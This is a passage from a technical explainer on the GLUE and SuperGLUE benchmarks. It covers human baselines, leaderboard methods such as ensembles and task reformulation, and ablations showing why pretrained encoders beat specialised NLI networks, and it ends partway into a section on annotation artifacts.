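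DeBERTa is an encoder that learns by filling in hidden words, as BERT does. BERT adds each word's vector to its position's vector at the start, while DeBERTa keeps the two separate and computes attention from both. Microsoft gives the example of "deep" and "learning", which are much more closely related when they are next to each other than when they are in different sentences. This attention depends on the distance between words, so DeBERTa adds each word's absolute position just before it predicts the hidden words. This helps with sentences like "a new store opened beside the new mall", where the words around "store" and "mall" are similar but only "store" is the subject. The version in the table has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights.

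### How people scored 87.1

Nangia and Bowman produced the human estimate in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). They hired crowd workers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and turned away those who got less than 65% right. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test examples per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority vote counted as the human answer.

The table compares the result with BERT-large and the best system of May 2019, a version of MT-DNN. For tasks with two measures, it gives their average, as the GLUE website does.

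| Task | People | BERT-large | Best system, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| All nine | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Without WNLI | 85.9 | 82.4 | 86.2 |

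People did worse than both systems on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched the existing labels for QQP, the Quora questions. BERT could learn the labellers' habits from 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had 20. BERT-large averaged only 68.5 when fine-tuned on at most 500 examples per task.

The estimate of 87.1 is also low for people who know a task well. Five linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3 on a sample of CoLA, against 66.4 for the crowd workers. On the test examples where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Passing 87.1 therefore means doing better than briefly trained crowd workers. Whether it also means understanding the text depends on how far the datasets can be solved without it.

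In May 2019, people scored 3.2 points higher than the best system on GLUE. They gained 3.4 points over it from WNLI alone, because the system did no better on that task than always giving the more common answer. On the other eight tasks, the system was about level with people. Its 0.3-point lead on those tasks is unreliable because it was scored on a revised version of QNLI that had raised BERT's accuracy by 1.6 points.

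### Training on several tasks at once

MT-DNN starts from BERT-large. In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) trained it on all the GLUE tasks together. Each batch came from one task and updated both that task's output layer and the shared layers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy on each task.

Sharing layers across tasks raised the GLUE score from 80.5 to 82.7. More than half of the gain came from RTE, a small dataset on which accuracy rose from 70.1% to 81.4%, adding about 1.3 points to the nine-task average. RTE benefits from sharing layers with MNLI for the same reason that it benefits from training on MNLI first.

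Two months later the group added *knowledge distillation*, which trains one network to imitate several. In *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned three MT-DNNs on each of four tasks and averaged their probabilities. They then trained a single new MT-DNN on both these averages and the correct labels.

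For an ambiguous sentence, the averaged predictions carry more information than a label. The film-review label for "Tom and I had an interesting conversation" has to be either positive or negative, but the average of three networks' predictions might be a 0.6 probability of positive. The distilled network scored 83.7, higher than an ensemble that another group had entered.

### Ensembles

Most later leaders submitted ensembles themselves. Liu and colleagues got RoBERTa's score of 88.5 by combining the predictions of five to seven networks on each task, so the entry contains at least 45 fine-tuned networks. They did not use multi-task training, but they started the networks for RTE, MRPC and STS-B from one already fine-tuned on MNLI.

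On SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, a single DeBERTa model scored 89.9 and an ensemble scored 90.3, which gives a rough idea of how much an ensemble adds. By 2020 such methods were so common that ELECTRA's GLUE entry was named "ELECTRA-Large + Standard Tricks".

### QNLI as a ranking task

In its original form, QNLI pairs a question with one sentence at a time. The developers of MT-DNN instead grouped the candidate sentences for each question and trained the network to score the right one highest. If Rel(Q, A) is the network's score for question Q and sentence A, and A⁺ is the sentence with the answer, the training loss is

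L = −log [ exp(Rel(Q, A⁺)) / Σ exp(Rel(Q, A)) ]

where the sum covers all the candidates for that question.

Suppose a question has two candidates, and a classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.45 and the wrong one 0.30. Judged separately, both are labeled "no", which is incorrect for the first. A ranking system labels the higher-scoring candidate "yes" and the other "no", so it gets both right. It uses the information that one of the candidates is correct, which the original task does not provide.

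On the dev set of QNLI's first version, ranking raised BERT-large's score from 90.5% to 96.1%. XLNet and RoBERTa also used ranking for their leaderboard entries, and scored 98.6% and 98.9% on the test set. The RoBERTa paper warns that ranking makes the task significantly easier and that the results are not directly comparable with BERT's. For its dev set comparison with BERT, it used ordinary classification, and RoBERTa scored 94.7%.

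### WNLI in a new form

GPT scored 53.4% on WNLI, the pronoun task. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 65.1% and raised GPT's GLUE score from 72.8 to 74.1.

In mid-2019 several groups made rapid progress by turning the task back into a choice between nouns, often adding automatically generated pronoun examples. For RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues used a version of the data that marks the pronoun and the noun in question. In the carrot example, where a pin comes out of a carrot and "it had a hole", a program finds the other nouns in the text, such as "the pin", and the network learns to score "the carrot" above them.

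The method needs a correct noun to compare with the others, so it could use only the examples labelled as entailment, fewer than half of the 635. RoBERTa still reached 89.0% without any outside pronoun examples, and XLNet reached 90.4%.

### How far one task moves the average

Because the nine tasks count equally, a change of nine points on any of them moves the GLUE score by one point.

| Change | Change in task score | Change in GLUE score |
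|---|---|---|
| WNLI, from the constant answer to RoBERTa's 89.0 | +23.9 | +2.7 |
| RTE, from BERT-large to MT-DNN | +11.3 | +1.3 |
| QNLI, from classification to ranking (BERT-large, dev set) | +5.6 | +0.6 |
| WNLI, two more correct answers out of 146 | +1.4 | +0.15 |
| XLNet's 88.4 to RoBERTa's 88.5 | | +0.1 |

The top score rose by 4.5 points between 24 May and early July 2019, when XLNet passed the human estimate. WNLI accounted for 2.8 of those points. If XLNet had given the same answer to every WNLI example, it would have scored 85.6 overall, below the human estimate. On the other eight tasks, it averaged about 88.2, compared with 85.9 for people.

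RoBERTa's lead of 0.1 points over XLNet is smaller than the effect of two WNLI questions. XLNet answered 132 of the 146 correctly and RoBERTa 130. Two more correct answers would have raised RoBERTa's lead to about 0.25 points, and two fewer would have put it behind XLNet. The ranking is therefore almost no evidence of which pretraining method is better. Comparisons with matched text and training budgets address that question more directly.

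Better pretraining did matter a great deal to the longer trend. The GLUE score rose by 8.0 points from BERT to RoBERTa, with WNLI contributing 2.7 points, RTE 2.0 and QNLI 0.7. Much of the gain from WNLI and QNLI came from changes to those tasks, but RTE improved mainly because the pretrained model was better. Even when both models were fine-tuned on RTE alone, RoBERTa led BERT-large by 16 points on the RTE dev set.

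Small differences in scores can also come from the version of the test data or the scoring. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives BERT's GLUE score as 80.2, while most other papers give 80.5. This difference is three times the gap between XLNet and RoBERTa.

### SuperGLUE

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded in 2019 that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress and built SuperGLUE to replace it. They asked other researchers for tasks, received about 30 proposals and chose eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but BERT could not yet do well.

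SuperGLUE kept RTE and the pronoun task, now with the pronoun and the noun marked. The other tasks include answering yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, choosing the more plausible cause of an event, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two phrases, such as "board" in "room and board" and "he nailed boards across the windows". As in GLUE, the score is a plain average over the tasks.

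CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists the scores for RoBERTa, T5, ERNIE 3.0 and ST-MoE below. (Its figure of 80.5 for BERT-large is the GLUE score.)

| Date | System | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Best BERT baseline | 71.5 |
| 2019 | Human estimate | 89.8 |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 |
| 2019 | T5 | 89.3 |
| 6 January 2021 | DeBERTa, single model | 89.9 |
| 6 January 2021 | DeBERTa, ensemble | 90.3 |
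| 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 | 90.6 |
| 2022 | ST-MoE | 91.2 |
| 8 October 2022 | Vega v2 | 91.3 |

The last score comes from *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), a report by a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com. A system passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE about a year and a half after the benchmark's release, compared with about 15 months for GLUE.

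DeBERTa's first lead over people on SuperGLUE was 0.1 points, which is too small to mean much. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that the benchmark's human scores are unreliable, partly because some come from only 100 test examples per task, with five workers voting on each. If people get 90% of a task right, a sample of 100 has a standard error of three points. One such task adds nearly 0.4 points of uncertainty to the eight-task average.

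### Encoders in 2026

Most recent comparisons use scores on GLUE's dev sets instead of results from the official website. In October 2026, Park and colleagues published a table covering encoders from BERT to their own UltraBERT. Its GLUE column averages eight tasks, excluding WNLI.

| Encoder | Release | Weights | GLUE, dev | MNLI | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2018 | 334 million | 85.2 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 56.2 |
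| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | 355 million | 88.9 | 90.2 | 86.6 | 68.0 |
| ModernBERT-large | 2024 | 395 million | 90.4 | 90.8 | 92.1 | 71.4 |
| Ettin | 2025 | 395 million | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 71.3 |
| UltraBERT | 2026 | 380 million | 91.0 | 91.3 | 93.9 | 71.2 |

ModernBERT takes several parts from recent LLMs. It encodes position by rotating each token's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens. Every third layer attends to the whole text and the others only to nearby tokens, which reduces computation enough to make inputs of up to 8,192 tokens practical. Ettin, the encoder half of the encoder and decoder pairs in *Seq vs Seq*, has a similar design.

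These averages cannot be compared with official leaderboard scores because they come from single networks, treat QNLI as ordinary classification, and score QQP by accuracy alone. The GLUE website averages QQP accuracy with F1, which is lower. For BERT-large, using accuracy alone raises the QQP score from about 81 to 91, which adds more than a point to an eight-task average. RoBERTa's 88.9 here is close to its official 88.5 only by coincidence.

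Park and colleagues copied the GLUE scores of all the older models in the table from earlier papers, which used different fine-tuning methods. BERT-large, for example, scores 83.8 on RTE in this table but 70.4 in the original BERT results, probably because the copied score comes from a model that had trained on MNLI first. The higher RTE score adds 1.7 points to BERT-large's GLUE average.

Park and colleagues checked their method by fine-tuning Ettin themselves and averaged 90.6, compared with 90.8 in the table. That 0.2-point difference is as large as UltraBERT's lead over Ettin. UltraBERT got three more of the 277 pairs in the RTE dev set right than Ettin did, which accounts for 0.14 points of its lead.

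### Why GLUE stopped separating the best systems

The best systems now score close to the limit that the labels allow. Crowd workers' majority votes matched the official MNLI labels 92.4% of the time, and the best encoders in the 2026 table reach 91.3% on the dev set. On CoLA the three newest encoders score between 71.2 and 71.4, about the same as the linguistics students, who were tested on different examples. Further gains would increasingly require a system to predict the labellers' arbitrary choices.

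Most of the remaining room for improvement was in small datasets, where chance and fine-tuning methods matter most. Microsoft reported that its later T-NLRv5 model was the first to match human performance on MNLI and RTE, which it described as the last two GLUE tasks where models still trailed people. Vega v1, a later leader from JD.com, scored 91.3 on GLUE, only half a point above DeBERTa.

Systems with high average scores had still made little progress on some kinds of inference. GLUE also has a hand-built diagnostic set, not counted towards the score, in which each sentence pair tests a particular phenomenon. In 2019 the best systems scored 0.42 on this set, measured by correlation, and people scored 0.80. Systems did no better than chance on some phenomena, and worse than chance on sentences with "or".

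The encoders of 2026 differ much more from RoBERTa-large on tasks outside GLUE. UltraBERT scores 2.1 points higher than RoBERTa-large on GLUE, but on LongEmbed, which tests finding information in long documents, it scores 74.9 to RoBERTa-large's 32.2. GLUE does not measure this difference because its inputs are single sentences or pairs, which Park and colleagues cut off at 128 tokens.

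## Why one pretrained network beat many specialised ones

BERT differed from networks such as ESIM in its architecture, its size, its pretraining and the amount of text it was trained on, so its scores alone do not show which difference mattered. Several groups have run experiments that change one of these at a time.

### Removing pretraining, then removing the Transformer

Radford and colleagues tested two altered versions of GPT. The first started from random weights and was trained only on each task's labelled examples. The second was still pretrained but used a single LSTM layer of 2,048 units instead of the 12-layer Transformer.

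| Task | Training examples | GPT | Transformer, no pretraining | Pretrained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 392,702 | 81.8 | 75.7 | 73.7 |
| QQP | 363,846 | 70.3 | 65.5 | 68.1 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 88.1 | 71.2 | 81.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 90.5 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 45.4 | 18.9 | 30.3 |
| STS-B | 5,749 | 82.0 | 30.9 | 71.8 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| RTE | 2,490 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
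| Average | | 74.7 | 59.9 | 69.1 |

Leaving out pretraining lowered the average score by 14.8 points, and about two thirds of that drop came from STS-B and CoLA. Replacing the 12-layer Transformer with a one-layer LSTM lowered the average by 5.6 points. This probably overstates the effect of the architecture, because the LSTM was also a much smaller network.

On MNLI the order is reversed, and the Transformer without pretraining beat the pretrained LSTM by two points. MNLI has nearly 400,000 labelled pairs, so a Transformer can learn a lot from the labels alone. However, the Transformer without pretraining still scored 2.6 points below the best single specialised network in Radford and colleagues' comparison, which averaged 78.3 over the matched and mismatched test sets. The Transformer architecture alone would therefore not have displaced specialised networks on this task.

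### The alignment step inside self-attention

ESIM has a layer that aligns the words of two sentences. BERT instead takes both sentences as a single input, and self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens in it. Devlin and colleagues point out that earlier networks usually encoded the two texts separately and then applied attention between them, whereas BERT's self-attention does both at once.

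Leaving out the special tokens, the attention scores for a premise and a hypothesis form four blocks:

| | Premise keys | Hypothesis keys |
|---|---|---|
| **Premise queries** | context within the premise | alignment of premise words with hypothesis words |
| **Hypothesis queries** | alignment of hypothesis words with premise words | context within the hypothesis |

The two alignment blocks do the work of ESIM's scores eᵢⱼ. The softmax runs over a whole row, so each word divides its weight between the two sentences. If λᵢ is the share that premise word i gives to the hypothesis, its output is

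outputᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) pᵢ + λᵢ ãᵢ

Here pᵢ is a weighted average over the premise and ãᵢ is a weighted average over the hypothesis. The weights in ãᵢ equal those from a softmax over the hypothesis words alone, because dividing by λᵢ cancels the premise's part of the total. So ãᵢ is ESIM's soft match, computed from value vectors.

The earlier ESIM example had "kid" and "playing" in the premise and "kid" and "nap" in the hypothesis. If one attention head uses those vectors directly as queries, keys and values, without the division by √d, the scores of "playing" are 0 and 5 in the premise, and 0 and 3 in the hypothesis. "Playing" therefore puts 12% of its attention weight on the hypothesis, and 95% of that 12% goes to "nap", as in ESIM. The output combines the weighted averages for the premise and the hypothesis, 0.88 × (0.01, 1.99, 0.99) + 0.12 × (0.09, 1.91, −0.95), which is (0.02, 1.98, 0.75).

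A Transformer layer also adds the word's own vector to the attention output. If the learned matrices reverse the sign of ãᵢ, the sum contains the difference aᵢ − ãᵢ, which ESIM's designers built in by hand, and the feed-forward layer can use it. Different heads can handle context and alignment. BERT-large can repeat the alignment in each of its 24 layers, while ESIM aligns only once.

A hand-built alignment layer probably adds little to a pretrained encoder. Peters, Ruder and Smith found that ESIM on top of a frozen BERT-base scored 84.6 on MNLI, the same as BERT-base fine-tuned without ESIM.

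### Pretrained convolutions

If alignment matters, a pretrained network without self-attention should do well on single texts and badly on pairs. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* using convolutions. These update each token from its neighbours within a fixed window, often seven tokens wide, with weights that do not depend on how well two tokens match.

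Researchers trained three kinds of convolutional network and a Transformer, each with about 230 million weights, to fill in missing stretches of the same web text. All had an encoder and a decoder, and the convolutional networks still used attention from the decoder to the encoder's output.

| Task | Transformer, no pretraining | Best convolution, no pretraining | Transformer, pretrained | Best convolution, pretrained |
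|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 84.8 | 85.9 | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| SST-2 | 78.4 | 82.8 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| Type of question (46 types) | 78.0 | 82.2 | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| AG News | 84.3 | 87.2 | 93.5 | 93.9 |

Pretraining added roughly 7 to 16 points for both Transformers and convolutional networks, so its benefit is not specific to Transformers. The differences between the pretrained networks are too small to show that convolutions are better, particularly since the table reports only the best of three.

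The convolutional networks did much worse than the Transformer on tasks involving pairs of texts. They scored about 75% on MNLI, compared with about 84% for the Transformer, and their F1 on SQuAD was about 70, compared with about 90. Adding a single layer of attention between the two sentences, of the kind designed by hand for ESIM, raised the MNLI score to about 83% and closed most of the gap.

### State-space models and other recent encoders

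A *state-space model* resembles an LSTM but updates its memory with a linear formula:

xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ, yₖ = C xₖ + D uₖ

Here uₖ is the input at token k, xₖ is the memory and yₖ is the output. Because the recursion is linear, the network can compute every position at once as one long convolution, which removes the LSTM's main speed problem. The weight of one token on another depends only on the distance between them.

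*Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) compared such layers with self-attention in networks about the size of BERT-large. It also tested a *gated* design, which multiplies the summary of the context, entry by entry, by a vector computed from the token itself.

| Network | MNLI, 11 billion tokens | GLUE average, 11 billion tokens | GLUE average, 29 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
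| Self-attention | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| State-space layers | 78.4 | 77.2 | 79.8 |
| Self-attention, gated | 82.2 | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| State-space layers, gated | 82.6 | 83.3 | 84.8 |

Plain state-space layers lost five or six points on average, although they filled in hidden words about as well during pretraining. The gated version matched self-attention without scoring tokens against one another. A pretrained network therefore needs some way to relate two sentences, but it can do so without explicit alignment, which qualifies the result on convolutions. Gating may work because the multiplication lets the effect of the context depend on the word, much like the entry-by-entry product in ESIM. During fine-tuning on MNLI, some of the long-distance weights also spread over longer distances, as a network would need to link two sentences.

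Later results are mixed and depend heavily on which BERT each group uses for comparison. Hwang, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra*, built a two-directional version of Mamba, a state-space model whose updates depend on the input. It averaged 84.3 on GLUE, 0.8 points above their BERT. In *Linear Attention for Efficient Bidirectional Sequence Modeling* (2025), a BERT the size of BERT-base averaged 81.4, and three encoders with a form of attention that omits the softmax and needs less computation averaged 78.4 to 78.6. The two BERT averages differ by about two points, more than Hydra's lead.

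The 2025 comparison also lists Hydra's published scores, which average 2.9 points above BERT's. Almost all of that lead comes from CoLA, where Hydra scores 77.5 and BERT 56.8. Hydra's CoLA score is probably plain accuracy, which is higher than the correlation usually reported for that task. On the other seven tasks, Hydra averages 85.2 and BERT 84.9.

*MaBERT* (Kim and Park, 2026) compared networks that all had 12 layers and the same pretraining recipe. After a tenth of BERT's training steps, a network of only Mamba layers scored 74.5 on MNLI, one of only Transformer layers scored 79.6, and the best mixture, with two Mamba layers before each Transformer layer, scored 80.9. The standard deviation between seeds was about 1.4 points, so the mixture clearly beat Mamba alone, but its 1.3-point lead over the Transformer is uncertain.

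With the full number of steps, the mixture scored 83.5 on MNLI, against 82.6 for BERT and 83.8 for DeBERTa. Its Mamba layers skip the padding that fills out short inputs, and it classifies from a weighted average of all the tokens. Without these two changes, it scored 80.3.

Acharya and Hammoud (2026) reported in *Avey-B* that their attention-free encoder beat BERT on every benchmark they tried. It also consistently beat RoBERTa and ModernBERT on labelling individual words and on retrieval, but Acharya and Hammoud do not claim a consistent lead over those two models on other tasks. The encoder divides a text into pieces and finds the pieces most relevant to each one. Some of its layers then weight tokens by the cosine similarity of their vectors. It has no queries or keys, but it still matches tokens by content, so its success is only weak evidence that such matching is unnecessary.

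The main advantage of these designs is speed on long texts. At 4,096 tokens, MaBERT trained 2.4 times as fast as the average Transformer encoder it was compared with. At 96,000 tokens, Avey-B ran 3.4 times as fast as ModernBERT. GLUE's inputs are far too short to benefit from this.

### Size

Devlin and colleagues pretrained six sizes of BERT on the same text with the same procedure. Each task score is the average dev-set score of five fine-tuning runs.

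| Network | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | Perplexity on hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 12 heads, vectors of 768 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 88.4 | 5.84 |
| 6 layers, 3 heads, vectors of 768 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 90.7 | 5.24 |
| 6 layers, 12 heads, vectors of 768 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 | 4.68 |
| 12 layers, 12 heads, vectors of 768 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.9 | 3.99 |
| 12 layers, 16 heads, vectors of 1,024 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 3.54 |
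| 24 layers, 16 heads, vectors of 1,024 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 | 3.23 |

Accuracy rose by 8.7 points on MNLI and 8.0 on MRPC from the smallest network to the largest. The MRPC gain is surprising because one would normally expect a network with 340 million weights to overfit about 3,600 sentence pairs. Devlin and colleagues argued that size helps on small tasks as long as the network has had enough pretraining and starts fine-tuning with very few random weights. Earlier studies, which used frozen features, had found that making the pretrained network larger gave mixed results or stopped helping beyond a certain size.

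Without pretraining, a larger network may do no better than a smaller one. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a small ELECTRA with 14 million weights and a RoBERTa-base with 110 million on ten classification datasets, starting from random weights. RoBERTa-base did no better on eight of them and was less than half a point better on the other two. On MNLI it scored 31.8%, slightly worse than guessing, while the small ELECTRA scored 65.5%.

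Pretrained networks also did not need to be large to beat specialised ones. The same small ELECTRA has about three times as many weights as ESIM, and with ordinary pretraining it scored 82.3% on the MNLI dev set. GPT, with roughly eight times as many weights as this ELECTRA, scored about the same on the test set.

### How much text pretraining needs

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues studied RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, along with the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They tested the models' grammatical knowledge in several ways and fine-tuned them on five SuperGLUE tasks, including RTE.

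The models learned most of the grammar within 100 million words. By one measure, 90% of the possible improvement came within the first 20 million. But on most of the SuperGLUE tasks, scores rose fastest beyond 1 billion words, and most showed no sign of levelling off at 30 billion. The models therefore needed something besides grammar for these tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it was common-sense knowledge, or the ability to use grammar they had already learned.

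However, in experiments with T5, pretraining on about 500 million words worked nearly as well as pretraining on 34 billion. The T5 runs all processed the same total number of tokens, repeating the smaller corpora many times, while the smaller RoBERTa models stopped training early. Repetition may therefore make up for a lack of new text. RoBERTa's results are consistent with this, because longer training on BERT's two sources helped far more than adding new ones.

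Krishna and colleagues took the idea to an extreme and pretrained each network only on the text of the task's own training set, ignoring the labels, before fine-tuning on the same examples. They measured the benefit as a share of what standard pretraining on books and Wikipedia provides:

benefit = (own text − random start) / (standard pretraining − random start)

On MNLI, this is (78.4 − 65.5) / (82.3 − 65.5), or 77%. The table shows the small ELECTRA.

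| Task | Text in the training set | Random start | Own text | Standard pretraining | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 27 MB | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 131% |
| QQP | 43 MB | 82.9 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 104% |
| MNLI | 65 MB | 65.5 | 78.4 | 82.3 | 77% |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 19 MB | 15.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 | 78% |

Across the ten classification datasets, pretraining on corpora 10 to 500 times smaller than the standard one gave, on average, 104% of the benefit of standard pretraining. These percentages can mislead when scores span a narrow range. On AG News, for example, 131% amounts to a lead of 0.6 points. Standard pretraining led by 3.9 points on MNLI and 13.0 points on SQuAD, which both require relating two texts.

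The task's own text had no special advantage, since pretraining on the same quantity of random Wikipedia text gave 78.6 on MNLI. A network pretrained only on MNLI's sentences averaged 78.3 on GLUE, against 79.4 with standard pretraining and 53.2 from random initialisation. One pretrained on 1.4 GB of Amazon reviews averaged only 66.1. Shuffling the sentences within these small corpora also lowered GLUE scores considerably. In MNLI's text, a premise appears next to its hypotheses, so the network can learn how related sentences fit together.

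### Why the gain is largest with few labels

Comparing MNLI with RTE, which has less than 1% as many training pairs, shows how the benefit of pretraining depends on the number of labelled examples.

| System | Data | MNLI, matched | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best before GPT | test | 80.6 | 61.7 |
| GPT | test | 82.1 | 56.0 |
| BERT-large | test | 86.7 | 70.1 |
| BERT-large | dev | 86.6 | 70.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | dev | 90.2 | 86.6 |

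BERT-large scored almost the same on the dev and test sets, so a rough comparison across all the table's rows is reasonable. MNLI accuracy rose by about 10 points and RTE accuracy by about 25.

A network that starts from random weights has to learn both English and the task from the same labelled pairs. MNLI has enough pairs to teach a good deal of both, but RTE's 2,490 are far too few. BERT-large adds only 2,048 new weights for RTE. Its other weights are pretrained and already relate words to their context, so fine-tuning mainly has to teach the network which differences between sentences matter. This fits Aghajanyan and colleagues' finding that adjusting a few hundred to a few thousand numbers is enough for most of the score on MRPC.

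However, pretraining does not guarantee a large gain on a small dataset. In GPT's ablation, it added only 2.2 points on RTE. GPT was pretrained only on books, while BERT had four times as much text and RoBERTa also had much more training.

The gain from pretraining also depends on how well earlier systems scored. MRPC has only 3,668 training pairs, yet BERT-large gained just 3.3 points over earlier systems, which had already reached 86.0. BERT's largest gain was on CoLA, a set of 8,551 sentences, where the score rose from 35.0 to 60.5. The task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, which depends on knowledge that ordinary text supplies in abundance.

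### Released weights and one code base

Researchers switched to BERT so quickly partly for its higher scores, but also because Google released its code and pretrained weights, so the most computationally demanding work was already done. According to Devlin and colleagues, anyone starting from those weights could reproduce any result in their paper within an hour on one Cloud TPU, or in a few hours on a graphics processor. BERT-large took about half an hour to reach an F1 of 91.0 on the SQuAD dev set.

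BiDAF took about 20 hours to train for SQuAD alone, and researchers had to design its network first. With BERT, the same program handled sentiment, inference and question answering after a change to the input format and the output layer. Improving the pretrained network helped on every task, while improving ESIM's alignment layer helped only on tasks with two sentences.

Fine-tuning took little compute, which probably raised scores too, because developers could try several learning rates and random seeds and combine many networks in one leaderboard entry. The released Transformer weights also made it harder for other architectures to compete, because a new design had none and needed its own pretraining before anyone could compare it fairly. Tay and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had applied large-scale pretraining almost only to Transformers, which made it easy to confuse the success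 of pretraining with the success of the architecture.

### Causes that remain entangled

The evidence best supports pretraining as the explanation. It improved Transformers, LSTMs and convolutional networks, and without it the Transformer scored lower than specialised networks on MNLI. Architecture mattered less, as long as the network had an effective way to relate two texts.

The gain cannot be divided into a fixed share for each cause, because the causes depend on one another. For example, a larger network helped after pretraining but not from a random start. GPT's ablation cannot show whether the architecture's benefit also depends on pretraining, since it has no LSTM without pretraining. The larger BERTs also used more computation per training step, which accounts for part of their advantage.

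It is also unclear how much of the benefit of pretraining comes from knowledge of language and how much from a better starting point for training. On the PAWS paraphrase dataset, both of Krishna and colleagues' networks scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing, when they started from random weights, and over 97% after pretraining on the dataset's own text. The labelled examples were the same in both cases, so the networks with random weights had failed to train at all. Better training settings might have fixed this, which would reduce estimates of the gain from pretraining.

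LSTMs must process words in order, which makes them slow to pretrain on billions of tokens, so it is hard to tell how much of their disadvantage comes from the architecture and how much from the hardware. None of these experiments trained an LSTM at BERT-large's size, or pretrained a scaled-up ESIM, including its alignment layer, on BERT's text. Pretraining such an ESIM would be the most direct test of whether specialised designs lost because they were specialised or because most of their weights had never been pretrained.

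## Cues in the data that give away the answer

Pretraining accounts for most of the rise in scores, but a system can earn much of its score on SNLI and MNLI without comparing the premise with the hypothesis. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their wording gives clues to the label, so a classifier given only the hypothesis can label about two thirds of SNLI correctly.

### How writing to order leaves traces

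Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers, who had to write one hypothesis per label for each premise, fell back on a few habits, probably to save time. One SNLI premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. Its three hypotheses are, in substance:

- There are at least three people on the dock (entailment).
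- The woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral).
- She is not taking money for any of the sticks (contradiction).

The entailed sentence leaves out detail, the neutral one adds a purpose and the contradiction adds a negation. These patterns recur throughout the data. Entailed hypotheses contain generic words, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar, because a vaguer statement is still true. Neutral ones add adjectives like "tall" and "sad" or give a reason, and "because" appears in 4.1% of MNLI's neutral hypotheses. Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" and "never", or "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo.

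Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Certain words in SNLI appear far too often with one label, even though the labels are correct. The instructions to annotators may have encouraged this. Their example turns two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors" and makes a neutral sentence by adding "to catch a stick".

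### Scoring one word

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a word points to a label by the share of its hypotheses that have that label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Of 108 SNLI hypotheses containing "sleeping", about 95 were contradictions, a share of 0.88. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would have a share of about 0.33. "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, for a share of 1.

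Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares that share with the label's overall frequency:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ] = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

An uninformative word scores 0, "sleeping" scores log(0.88/0.33) = 0.97, and "nobody" scores log 3 = 1.10. But a word that occurs only once would also score 1.10 with its one label. To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each word's count with each label. With these small counts, "sleeping" scores log[(195/408)/0.33] = 0.36, "nobody" scores 0.26, and a word that occurs once scores 0.01. "Sleeping" now ranks above "nobody" because there is more evidence for it. The added 100 matters only for rarer words in SNLI's 550,000 training pairs.

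Even the strongest cues appear in only a small share of the hypotheses, so no single word is enough to predict the labels for much of the dataset. The classifiers do well by combining many weak cues.

### Labelling without the premise

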